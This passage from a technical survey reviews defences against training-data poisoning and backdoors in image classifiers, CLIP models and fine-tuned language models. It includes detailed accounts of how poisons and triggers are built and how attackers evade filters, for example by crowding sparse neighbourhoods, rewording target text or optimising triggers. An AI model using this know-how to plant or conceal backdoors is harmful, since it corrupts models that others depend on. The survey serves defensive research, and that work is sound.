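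The most direct experiments on poisoning an autoencoder come from industrial control. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors that monitor the sensors of a small water-treatment plant built for research. The autoencoder reconstructs recent readings and raises an alarm when the error stays above a threshold. Operators retrain it regularly on new readings that caused no alarm, because pumps and sensors change with age.

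The attacker controls one sensor, knows the detector completely, and eventually wants to report a false reading, such as a low water level while the tank overflows. He first sends slightly false readings, waits until the detector has been retrained on them, and then moves closer to the reading he wants. In the simpler of two methods, each step covers half of the remaining distance, or less if that would raise an alarm. The other method calculates the most effective readings by working backwards through the training steps.

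Kravchik and Shabtai initially concluded that detectors of this kind are hard to manipulate through poisoning. Four of their ten attacks succeeded, and only after they had made the false readings less extreme. One of the four needed no poisoning because the detector already accepted its readings, and lowering the detection threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

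A revised study later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), had less reassuring results. It simulated seven attacks by altering normal readings. When the autoencoder processed two time steps at once, the step-by-step method hid all seven attacks using 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. With windows of 30 time steps, the method hid six and needed 5 to 39 sequences. The two studies simulated the attacks differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

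Lower thresholds and longer windows made poisoning harder, and the longer windows only slightly reduced the detector's ordinary performance. Running two detectors side by side also helped. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to hide one false reading from a detector with a short window, 5 from one with a long window, and 62 from both together.

Cleaning a fixed image collection is different from protecting the plant. The plant's detector starts out clean and learns only from data it has accepted, so the attacker must advance in small steps. If a defender fits an autoencoder once to the whole suspect collection, all the poisons influence it from the beginning. Physical laws also link the plant's readings (water flowing into a tank must raise its level), whereas an attacker can change a few pixels in an image without contradicting the others. However, the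 plant's attacker only has to get past the detector, while poisoned images must also damage the model trained on them. The plant's detector is more like filters that learn from a stream of accepted data, such as spam filters.

### Direction instead of size

Some newer tests measure what a reconstruction leaves out in feature space. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, do this without an autoencoder. They first train a classifier on the suspect data and use one of its layers as the encoder. They then rebuild each image's embedding $h$ as a weighted average of the embeddings $h_j$ of 30 clean images with the same label, choosing the weights separately for each image:

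$$r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

The residual $r$ is the part that no mixture of clean images can reproduce, and its length is a reconstruction error. SCR searches for a direction in which many residuals of one class are shifted together. It selects the classes where this shift is unusually strong and scores each image in them by how far its residual extends in that direction, not by the residual's length. The residuals of clean images determine the threshold.

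The table compares the two scores on twelve backdoor attacks that poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. It shows the average share of poisons caught with each score, with the rest of the method unchanged.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |
| Residual along the shared direction | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

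Dilution also explains this gap. Suppose residuals of clean images vary with standard deviation 1 in each of 8,000 dimensions, and a trigger shifts them by 6 in one direction. The squared length of a clean residual has a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of about 126. The shift raises that mean by 36, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is hard to detect, even though the shift is 6 standard deviations along its own direction.

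Finding that direction requires poisons that resemble one another, so the clustering that hides poisons from a nearest-neighbor score helps to expose them here. Training the encoder on the poisoned data may also help, because a network that has learned the backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, which should make the shift larger. However, the same training makes a label vote less effective against clean-label poisons.

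SCR flagged 2.0% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on the other two datasets. It removed nothing when the data contained no poisons. Without the step that selects suspicious classes, the false positive rate rose to 47–63%, because the method then found a shared direction in every class. After filtering and retraining, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average, compared with 60–94% after random deletion of the same number of images per class.

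The main drawback is the need for clean images. At 30 per class, CIFAR-10 needs 300 and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, needs 6,000. Detection got worse with much smaller sets. Rebuilding each embedding from only its nearest clean image failed on the two larger problems and caught 18% of the poisons on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a single target class, since SCR identifies suspicious classes by comparing them with the rest.

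This class-by-class comparison is not possible with unlabeled image collections. For encoders trained on such collections, *DEFUSE* (2026) uses public generative models to rebuild a picture from an image's embedding, then compares the content of the rebuilt picture and the original instead of their pixels. If a trigger dominates the embedding, the rebuilt picture should show something other than the original, no matter how few pixels the trigger covers. The method needs the suspect encoder, so a defender who wants to clean a training set with it must first train an encoder on the poisoned data.

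## Local density in CLIP embeddings of web images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of an outlier score against backdoors in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They added a few poisons to about 600,000 face photographs, averaged all the training images, and deleted the 5% of photographs farthest from that average in pixel space. This removed about 30,000 photographs but none of the poisons.

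They tested the filter against two attacks. In one, the attacker adds five slightly altered copies of one person's photograph and labels them with another person's name. The pixels show an ordinary face, so a score that ignores labels has nothing to detect. In the other, the attacker faintly blends a pair of glasses into photographs of many people. With a blend of 20%, each affected pixel is 0.8 times the original plus 0.2 times the glasses. Suppose the original and the glasses both lie at distance $D$ from the average on those pixels, in unrelated directions. The blend then lies at

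$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}\; D \approx 0.82\,D$$

so blending moves the image closer to the average, and lowering the threshold would delete clean images first.

Huang and colleagues had much more success detecting backdoors in captioned web images. They measured the density around each image's CLIP embedding instead of the distance between its pixels and a global average.

### Why CLIP needs so few poisons

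CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching embeddings to a picture and its caption. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1. Training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i^\top v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i^\top v_j/\tau)}$$

plus the same expression with images and captions exchanged. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest captions dominate. The loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. The finished model can classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, and the model picks the caption nearest to the image.

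An attacker can paste a trigger into assorted pictures and give them captions that mention, say, a banana. Training then pulls images with the trigger toward captions about bananas. Huang and colleagues report almost perfect attack success with 0.01% of the data poisoned, which is 300 pairs in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images.

A likely reason is that any one object may appear in only a few hundred or a few thousand of the three million captions, and it looks different each time, while the trigger always looks the same. The trigger can therefore become the most reliable sign of the target caption.

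The same reasoning applies to classifiers with many classes, so the contrast with supervised learning is smaller than the usual estimate of 1–10% suggests. One of Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 57 poisoned examples, also about 0.01% of the training set.

### Two density scores

Huang and colleagues found that when a CLIP model is trained on data containing poisoned images, those images have much sparser neighborhoods in its embedding space than clean ones do. A poisoned image's nearest neighbors are relatively far from it but close to their own neighbors. Density ratios such as LOF measure this difference. Paudice and colleagues had earlier tried LOF on a few hundred emails and digits.

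The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) leaves out LOF's smoothing step and uses only distances to the $k$-th neighbor. As Huang and colleagues define it, the score of an example $q$ is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Suppose $k=3$ and an image's $k$-distance, the distance to its third-nearest neighbor, is 0.6. Its three neighbors have $k$-distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing 0.6 by each gives 2, 1.5 and 2, so the image's score is their average, 1.83. If the neighbors' $k$-distances were also 0.6, the score would be 1, although the image's $k$-distance would not change.

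A ratio of distances understates the difference in density when the data have many dimensions, because the volume of a ball in $m$ dimensions grows with the $m$-th power of its radius. If one point's nearest neighbors are twice as far away as another's, the region around it is about 1/4 as dense in two dimensions and 1/1,024 as dense in ten.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) corrects for this by raising each ratio to a power:

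$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}$$

The exponent is the local intrinsic dimension (LID) around the neighbor, which measures how fast the number of points grows with distance from it. The defender estimates it from the neighbor's own neighbors:

$$\text{LID}(o) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p \in N_k(o)} \log \frac{d(o,p)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

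If the three distances from $o$ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the estimate is about 2. If they are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.3, it is about 12, because in high dimensions most points in a ball lie near its surface.

The image that scored 1.83 under SLOF scores about 700 under DAO if the local dimension is 10 around all three neighbors, since $(2^{10} + 1.5^{10} + 2^{10})/3 \approx 702$. Only the ranking of the scores matters, and DAO changes it when the dimension varies across the data. An image 20% farther from its neighbors than they are from theirs scores 1.2 under SLOF whatever the local dimension, but under DAO it scores 1.4 where the dimension is 2 and about 237 where it is 30.

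The correction also adds noise. With 16 neighbors, the standard error of the estimated dimension is about a quarter of its value. A true dimension of 10 could easily be estimated as 7.5 or 12.5, and a ratio of 2 would then contribute anywhere from about 180 to about 5,800.

### Results on web collections

Huang and colleagues tested their detectors on CC3M and two larger collections of captioned images, CC12M and RedCaps. The triggers included patches, blended patterns, a color filter, stripes and a slight warping of the whole image. They also tested clean-label attacks and attacks that used several triggers at once. The density-ratio scores detected the poisoned data with high accuracy, while detectors designed for supervised learning could fail.

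The small share of poisons helps explain why. Some supervised detectors, such as SCR, look for a shared shift within each class. If 10% of the images in a class of 5,000 are poisons, and the trigger shifts their embeddings by 6 standard deviations in one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 4.2, which is easy to detect. Captions provide no classes, so a defender would have to look for the shift across all of CC3M, where 300 poisons with the same shift raise the variance to only about 1.004. A local score compares each image with a few neighbors, so the size of the collection does not weaken the signal.

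Scoring and cleaning CC3M took less than 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, or at least 3,300 images per second. That time excludes training the encoder, which takes most of the compute. The defender trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, uses it to score the data, deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a second model on the rest. A company that has already trained a model can check its data with little extra compute, but anyone starting from scratch has to train twice.

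### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also applied the detector to CC3M without adding poisons. The images it flagged included 798 with similar content and the same caption, "The birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." These make up about 0.03% of the collection, nearly three times the share an attacker needs.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues used these images to reconstruct a trigger pattern, then tested it on a CLIP model trained on CC12M, as described on the project's web page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*. They added the pattern to every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and added the birthday-cake caption as one more class. The model chose that caption for 98.8% of the images. A similar pattern worked on a widely used public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models.

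Models probably learned this association from the 798 images, but the success rate alone does not prove it. An optimizer can often find a pattern that pushes images toward a chosen caption even in a model trained on ordinary data. A much lower success rate for captions that occur only once would be stronger evidence that repetition created the backdoor.

The detector also flagged many placeholder images. When a link expires, the website may return a standard "image unavailable" picture while the dataset keeps the old caption. The same picture then appears with many unrelated captions, and training cannot place its embedding near all of theirs. These pairs are false positives, but deleting them improves the data because their captions don't describe the image.

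When the search covers the whole collection, an image with hundreds of near-copies and the copies themselves are all very close to their sixteenth neighbors, so they would all score about 1. Repeated images can get high scores if the search covers only a random sample, which would include few of the copies. A sample of 4,000 images from CC3M would contain about one of the 798 cakes, and that cake's nearest neighbors would be other kinds of pictures.

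### An encoder that has learned the trigger

Training the encoder on poisoned data weakens a label vote, but it can create the very signal that a density score detects.

A small patch in the corner of an image has little effect on a clean encoder's embedding. Suppose an image's $k$-th neighbor is 0.5 away, its neighbors have the same $k$-distance, and adding the patch shifts the image's embedding by 0.1 in an unrelated direction. The distance to the $k$-th neighbor becomes $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.51$. In an encoder that has learned the backdoor, the patch has a much larger effect and may shift the embedding by 0.6 instead.

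| Encoder | Shift from the patch | Distance to $k$-th neighbor | SLOF | DAO, dimension 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Trained on the poisons | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 86 |

The calculation assumes that the patch does not bring the image close to a different group. If training moved the poisoned image into a dense cluster of banana pictures, its neighborhood would look normal again. Huang and colleagues observed sparse neighborhoods around poisoned images, which suggests that these images usually end up between groups, perhaps because the rest of the image still influences the embedding.

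The choice of encoder therefore depends on the attack. A defender who scores data with a downloaded CLIP model avoids the first training run but may miss triggers that the model never learned to encode. A clean encoder is more useful if the defender also keeps it frozen in the final system, because a trigger can then work only if it changes the frozen embedding.

Freezing a clean encoder does not prevent the backdoor. Chen and colleagues took a face network pretrained on clean data and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. Five altered copies of one photograph gave a 100% attack success rate. With one random blended pattern, 11 poisoned examples gave 99.9%, but another pattern needed more than a thousand.

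### How many poisons fit in a sparse region

An attacker can make a sparse region dense by adding enough poisoned images to it. If the encoder responds mainly to the trigger, the poisoned images all move in the same direction and end up near one another. Identical emails defeated the neighbor-distance filter on the Enron data in the same way. Searching for neighbors in a random sample of the data delays this effect because each search includes fewer poisoned images.

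The next table tracks a poisoned image as the attacker adds more poisoned images. The defender searches a random sample of 4,000 images for its 16 nearest neighbors. Each clean neighbor contributes a distance ratio of 2, and each poisoned neighbor contributes a ratio of 1 because it is as isolated as the image being checked. The local dimension is 10.

| Share of data poisoned | Other poisons in the sample | SLOF | DAO |
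|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 2.0 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1.75 | 768 |
| 0.3% | 12 | 1.25 | 257 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 1.0 | 1 |

DAO keeps a strong signal at higher poison counts than the other score does, because a few clean neighbors are enough to dominate its average. Both scores fail once the sample contains more than 16 other poisons, because each poison's neighbors are then all poisons.

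The defender can respond with a larger $k$. At $k=64$, a poison in the last row would have 20 poisoned and 44 clean neighbors and a SLOF of about 1.7. But a larger neighborhood also makes small groups of clean images look isolated. If the sample contains 30 aerial photographs of one kind, unlike anything else in it, their scores are ordinary at $k=16$ and suspicious at $k=64$. A smaller sample also contains fewer poisons, but the distances between clean images increase and the score becomes less local.

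Under these assumptions, the attacker has to poison about 0.5% of CC3M to hide, or 15,000 images instead of 300. That is an obstacle for someone who inserts images one by one, but less of one for someone who controls expired domains. If $10 buys 0.01% of a web dataset, 0.5% would cost about $500, though the cheapest domains would probably run out before that point.

### A less favorable retest

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Huang and colleagues' detector against 19 attacks as a baseline for its own filter. The attacks target CLIP models and models that generate text about images. The table gives the share of poisons each filter removed in some of these tests. The first filter deletes pairs whose image and caption have dissimilar CLIP embeddings.

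| Attack | Image–caption similarity | Huang and colleagues | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Mislabeled single images | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BadCLIP (optimized patch) | 97.7% | 13.2% | 99.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Shadowcast (altered images with fitting captions) | 0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Mean of 19 attacks | 36.5% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
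| Clean pairs removed, mean | 4.6% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

On the patch backdoor, the density detector removed 4.8% of the poisons and 5.0% of the clean pairs, so it did no better than deleting pairs at random. Huang and colleagues reported high accuracy on this kind of attack.

Crowding may explain this. The patch experiment used a 100,000-pair subset of CC3M, and all the filters' detection rates for this attack are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the data. That is fifty times the share that Huang and colleagues emphasize, and it is close to the share at which a density score with $k=16$ should fail according to the calculation above.

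The encoder may also explain why the results differ. Li and colleagues designed their comparison for a defender who filters the data before training the model. If they computed the density scores with a public encoder, that encoder had never learned the triggers, so their result is weak evidence about Huang and colleagues' procedure. If they first trained an encoder on the poisoned pairs, they failed to replicate Huang and colleagues' result.

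Li and colleagues found that density reveals little when the embeddings come from a clean public encoder. They compared poisoned examples from five successful attacks with clean examples, setting each threshold so that 5% of the clean examples exceeded it. For four attacks, the density of an image's neighborhood identified only 3–7% of the poisoned examples. It identified 75% for the fifth, MP-Nav, which they attribute to the attacker choosing images from one visual neighborhood. The density of text neighborhoods identified at most 5% for any attack. They measured plain density rather than SLOF or DAO ratios, but a ratio also cannot detect a trigger that barely changes the embedding.

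The patch attack's effect on trained models does not help settle the matter, and the detection rates are more informative. Attack success fell by 62.5 percentage points after the density detector filtered the data, even though 95% of the poisons remained. It fell by only 37.5 points with TraceGuard, which removed every poison. The changes for all the filters are multiples of 12.5 points, so the test probably used just eight images, and the undefended models evidently differed in how well the attack worked.

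### Comparing image and text neighborhoods

Density in one embedding space cannot detect a poisoned example that has ordinary neighbors. The Shadowcast attack, for example, pairs each image with a text that fits it, but slightly alters the image so that its embedding moves toward another concept. The image and the text can then each lie in a dense region, but among examples of different concepts. TraceGuard instead checks whether a pair's image and text have the same neighbors.

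One of its six scores starts from an example, moves to one of its nearest neighbors by image, and from there to one of that neighbor's nearest neighbors by text. It then makes the same two moves in the opposite order. If $P_x$ and $P_y$ contain the probabilities of moving between examples by image and by text, the score of example $i$ is

$$D(i) = \bigl\lVert (P_xP_y)_{i} - (P_yP_x)_{i} \bigr\rVert_2$$

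where the subscript selects row $i$. The score is zero when both routes lead to the same examples with the same probabilities. With the threshold at the same 5% of clean examples, it identified 90% of Shadowcast's poisons but only 16% of BadCLIP's and 9% of the Text-Guided Backdoor's.

Other scores are based on repeated phrases, or on whether deleting a phrase makes a caption more similar to the captions of nearby images. TraceGuard ranks the data in five ways using these scores and selects examples near the top of several rankings. It then extends or narrows the selection using phrases that are common in the selected examples but rare elsewhere. The scores are computed with public encoders, so the defender does not train a model first.

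TraceGuard deleted 5–10% of clean data from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture from several sources. It also gave inconsistent results on BadCLIP++. In the main test, where the reported rates imply that about 0.3% of the data was poisoned, it removed all of the poisons. When Li and colleagues varied the share of poisons in resampled data, it missed every poison at all four nonzero shares below 5%, while deleting 10% of the data. Performance in one collection is evidently a poor predictor of performance in another, even for the same attack.

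A high detection rate did not always stop an attack either. Against ToxicTextCLIP, a caption-based attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate run, deleting only the poisons TraceGuard found left a success rate of 79%, whereas deleting all poisons lowered it to 1.6%.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

An attacker who only supplies data has less control over a learned density score than over a pixel distance. He submits the poisons before the defender trains the encoder, so he has to predict where their embeddings will end up. The simplest way to hide them is to add more, which doesn't require this prediction. He can also optimize the trigger on a substitute model, as attackers do for feature collision. Li and colleagues cite earlier attacks that made poison embeddings resemble clean ones while keeping the backdoor.

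Hiding poisoned images from a filter sometimes weakens the attack. Li and colleagues altered the BadCLIP++ images so that their image and text neighborhoods agreed better, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Even with no filter in place, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 9%. The same kind of change lowered MP-Nav's success rate from 94% to 4%.

The Text-Guided Backdoor did not have this problem. When the attacker alternated between two wordings of the target text, TraceGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. Without a filter, the reworded attack succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the original wording, although its success varied widely between training runs. After filtering, it succeeded 16% of the time, about ten times as often as the original.

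## Embedding outlier scores on fine-tuning data for generative models

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained language model for a task on a few thousand examples, each pairing an instruction with the response the model should learn. They often collect these examples from users or download them from public repositories, so strangers can contribute to the training data. Because the fine-tuned model writes text instead of choosing a class, the earlier filters lose much of the information they relied on.

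### Instructions and responses instead of classes

A label vote works only when many examples share each label, as in CIFAR-10. In fine-tuning data, the response takes the place of the label, and nearly every response is unique. A defender can still check whether a response resembles the responses to similar instructions, but this helps only when an instruction has few good answers. The check suits translation better than poetry, because correct translations of a sentence share many words, while two good poems with the same title may share hardly any.

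Normal text is also diverse. A dataset that mixes translation, arithmetic and poetry has several distant clusters, and a clean example of a rare task can easily be more unusual than a poisoned example that imitates a common task.

The poison can be fluent and on topic as well. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built poisons that make a model mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever it does one kind of task. The task itself sets off the behavior, so the attack needs no separate trigger. One language model writes the poisoned responses, a second rates how naturally each mentions the country, and the attacker keeps the best of up to three attempts. With 10 poisons added to 1,000 clean examples, 11 of 12 models showed the behavior more than 70% of the time under the attack settings that worked best on each model. The average over all settings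 was 39%.

In some of these poisoned examples, a 500-word response mentions the country five times. If an encoder averages the vectors of all the words, those mentions contribute 1% of the average. The other 99% comes from an ordinary story or poem, much as a small trigger patch leaves most of an image's pixels unchanged.

A distance score could still detect the poisons in this benchmark. All 10 poisons belong to a single task, such as writing a poem from a title, that has no clean examples, while each of the 20 clean tasks has 50. If examples of the same task lie close together, every poison has a small distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor, because the nine other poisons are nearby. But its tenth-nearest neighbor must come from another task, so a score with $k$ between 10 and 49 could make all the poisons stand out. This would no longer work if the dataset contained a few dozen genuine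 poems.

### How much the encoder and the detector matter

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compares 33 ways of turning text into embeddings, each combined with ten detectors, on 12 datasets. The anomalies are ordinary texts of another kind, such as spam among personal messages, not poisons, so the benchmark measures an easier task than finding text that an attacker has written to blend in.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten detectors. GloVe is an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector. The LLaMA-2 and Mistral encoders are language models trained further to produce embeddings.

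| Normal texts | Anomalies | GloVe | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | OpenAI (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal phone messages | Spam | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| News on earnings and takeovers | Other news | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| One category of Wikipedia entries | Four other categories | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 19 discussion groups | "For sale" posts | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
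| Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Searching for spam with GloVe embeddings would do worse than chance, because they make spam look more normal than personal messages. This may be because a GloVe embedding averages over the words in a message, and the average for a longer message lies closer to the overall mean. Detection also depends on how a language model's output is reduced to a single vector. One LLaMA-3 encoder scored 0.91 on spam with the vector of the last token (a word or part of a word) but 0.72 with the average over all tokens.

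The last two rows are most like the problem of detecting poisoned fine-tuning data. When normal text covers 19 subjects, one more subject hardly stands out, and a fine-tuning set with many tasks has the same variety. Negative reviews are hard to detect because they discuss the same films in much the same vocabulary as positive ones, so the embeddings overlap. A poisoned response that differs from a clean one only in its opinion, or in one planted name, should be about as hard to find.

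The detectors differ as much as the encoders do. Averaged over all encoders and datasets, the autoencoder has an AUROC of 0.79, LOF and the k-th neighbor distance have 0.78, and Isolation Forest has 0.68, the second lowest of the ten detectors. Xiao and Fan conclude that deep detectors have no advantage over simple ones when the embeddings come from large language models. Their strongest evidence is that the k-th neighbor distance reaches 0.91 with the best encoder for each dataset, more than any other detector. But choosing the best encoder requires knowing which texts are anomalies, and a defender looking for an unknown poison doesn't know that. Averaged over all encoders, the same detector drops to 0.78.

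Asking a language model directly for anomaly scores works better on opinions. Xiao and Fan showed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 100 normal texts and asked it to rate how abnormal each new text was. This prompt scored 0.73 on the film reviews, compared with 0.54 for an autoencoder on Mistral embeddings. Over all 12 datasets, though, the prompt averaged 0.56 and the autoencoder 0.81.

### Poisoned mathematics exercises

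Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested text anomaly detectors against real poisons. Their attacker contributes to a shared dataset and wants the fine-tuned model to reveal questions that other people contributed. In each poison, the instruction asks for a question on a mathematics topic and the response gives one. Each clean example is a mathematics question followed by its solution.

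They mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 clean examples and tried three detectors:

- Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) learns a small set of vectors that stand for the main themes of normal text. An attention mechanism summarizes a new text in several ways, and the outlier score is the average cosine distance between these summaries and the theme vectors.
- DATE trains a network on puzzles made from the text itself, some about individual words and some about the whole sequence. A text scores high if the trained network does badly on such puzzles.
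- Simplified Isolation Kernel (SIK) starts from a language model's embedding, converts it into a long vector that is mostly zeros, and scores that vector.

Each detector ran separately on the instructions, the responses and the pairs. Furukawa and Oprea first removed repeated texts, then set the threshold to flag 2% of the remainder, which matches the share of poisons in the original mixture. The table shows the share of distinct poisoned texts that each detector caught.

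| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Of the nine configurations, five detected no poison, one (SIK on responses) did as well as flagging 2% of the texts at random, and three produced results that need closer examination.

CVDD on responses is the only clear success. Its precision was 36.9%, which works out to about 38 of 98 distinct poisoned responses caught, along with 65 clean ones flagged. Random flagging would have found two. The method probably works because a poisoned response is a question where a solution should be, though the same question would be normal as an instruction. When the detector runs on whole pairs, the share caught falls to 14%, because clean pairs also contain a mathematics question.

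Even this filter would probably not have stopped the attack. It leaves about 60 of the 100 poisons in the data, and Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 were enough. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 2.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word with no poison, 8.8% with 50 poisons, and 8.4% with 100.

DATE's 40% on instructions is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on only five distinct poisoned instructions. The attacker used five topics with 20 poisons each, and removing repeated texts left five instructions. The figures are consistent with a detector that flagged about 100 instructions and happened to include two of those five. Deleting every example with a flagged instruction would then remove 40 poisons and about 100 clean examples. But with so few poisoned instructions, the detector could easily have caught none or three instead of two.

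Repetition was the best clue to the poisoning, and removing repeated texts also discarded it. The poisons used five instructions 20 times each, while DATE's precision implies that about 5,000 distinct instructions remained, so few clean instructions can have repeated. Counting identical instructions would have found every poison, though an attacker can prevent this by varying the wording. In a weaker version of the attack, where a chatbot wrote the questions, the attacker used seven or eight different requests per topic. Extraction from the same Qwen model still rose, to 3.5%, compared with 8.4% in the stronger version. The chatbot's questions may explain more of that difference than the varied wording does.

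Furukawa and Oprea also had a language model judge each pair on whether it fit the task, answered the instruction, and respected safety and privacy. The judge caught 4.1% of the poisons, and its precision of 1.7% was slightly below the share of poisons in the data, so flagging the same number of pairs at random would have worked as well. This is unsurprising, because each pair is harmless on its own, such as a request for a mathematics question answered with a mathematics question.

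Other embedding scores might do better than those tested. The test left out k-th neighbor distance and LOF, which did better than CVDD and DATE in Text-ADBench. CVDD's results there also depended heavily on its word vectors, with an average AUROC of 0.71 with GloVe and 0.52 with BERT, an early transformer model. But poor detectors don't fully explain the failure, since *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Isolation Forest and three related filters on sentence embeddings also failed to remove a covert poison from instruction-tuning data.

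### Poisons that share a sentence

Counting repetitions works much better when the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed piece of text. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for this case that caught nearly all of the poisoned samples.

The attacker plants a backdoor in a model that translates text or answers questions. The trigger is a rare word, a pair of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or a particular sentence structure. The poisoned response is a correct answer followed by a fixed sentence, for example "Get out of my way!"

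Filtering the instructions works poorly against such triggers. ONION, an earlier method, removes each word in turn and measures how much more predictable the rest of the sentence becomes. It caught all the rare-word triggers, but it also flagged 59–85% of the clean examples. Chen and colleagues therefore examine the responses, in two steps.

The first step compares each response with the output of a small reference model that does the same task. The defender splits the response $Y$ into sentences $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ and computes

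$$\text{conf}(Y) = \min_j P_2(Y_j, Y_{\text{ref}})$$

where $P_2$ is the percentage of two-word sequences in the sentence that also occur in the reference output. A response is suspicious if this value is below 10. The minimum works like the worst window in AutoDetect, because one strange sentence is enough to make a long response suspicious. The planted sentence has nothing to do with the translation, so it scores close to zero.

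Many clean responses also look suspicious, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. In the experiments, the first step alone flagged 11–15% of the clean translations. The second step has to separate these from the poisoned examples.

It turns each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, which counts words as in the IMDB experiments but gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The k-means algorithm then groups the vectors into at most ten clusters. The defender keeps the cluster whose members lie farthest from their center on average and deletes the others, whereas a distance filter would delete the points farthest from the center.

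Suppose each vector has length 1, the planted sentence accounts for half of each poison's squared length, and the rest of the response differs from poison to poison. The center of the poisons is then their shared part, and each poison lies $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ from it. Clean responses with no words in common lie about 1 from their center, so the defender keeps the clean ones and deletes the poisons.

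Chen and colleagues poisoned 1–5% of each of three datasets, two of Chinese and English translations and one of questions and answers, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of trigger.

| Data | Poisons caught | Clean examples flagged | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered | Clean examples flagged when there is no poison |
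|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 (translation) | 96.2–97.6% | 0% | 90–92% | 0% | 4.7% |
| WMT18 (translation) | 99.7–99.8% | 0% | 80–91% | 0% | 0.04% |
| CoQA (questions) | 95.9–98.2% | 0% | 88–99% | 0% | 9.4% |

These results are excellent, and they include the attack's success after retraining, which many filter tests leave out. The method also takes little computation, needing about a fifth as much per example as ONION on the translation task.

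The last column shows that the filter deletes more clean examples when the data contains no poison. This happens because the defender always keeps only the loosest cluster, so if k-means splits clean data into several clusters, the rest are deleted. When poisons are present, they form the tight clusters, and the clean responses apparently stay together in the loose one. Losing 9% of the data did little harm here, but the lost examples are the ones most similar to one another, such as short stock answers, and a model could get worse at giving those.

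The rule can also miss a whole group of poisons. The attacker used three trigger words, each with its own planted sentence. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% poison, the filter caught only 65.4% of the rare-word poisons. When Chen and colleagues clustered everything without the reference model, at 2% poison, they caught 65.9% of the rare-word poisons and 33.1% of those with interjections. These rates are close to two thirds and one third, which suggests that one or two of the three groups ended up inside the loose cluster. If so, one backdoor could survive intact while the overall detection rate looked respectable.

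The reference model is most useful when poisons are rare. With 1% poison, clustering alone flagged 23–44% of the clean translations, while clustering after the reference step flagged none. The reference step removes most of the clean data before clustering, so poisons make up a larger share of what remains. That share rises from 1% to about 6% if the reference step flags all of the poisons and 15% of the clean examples.

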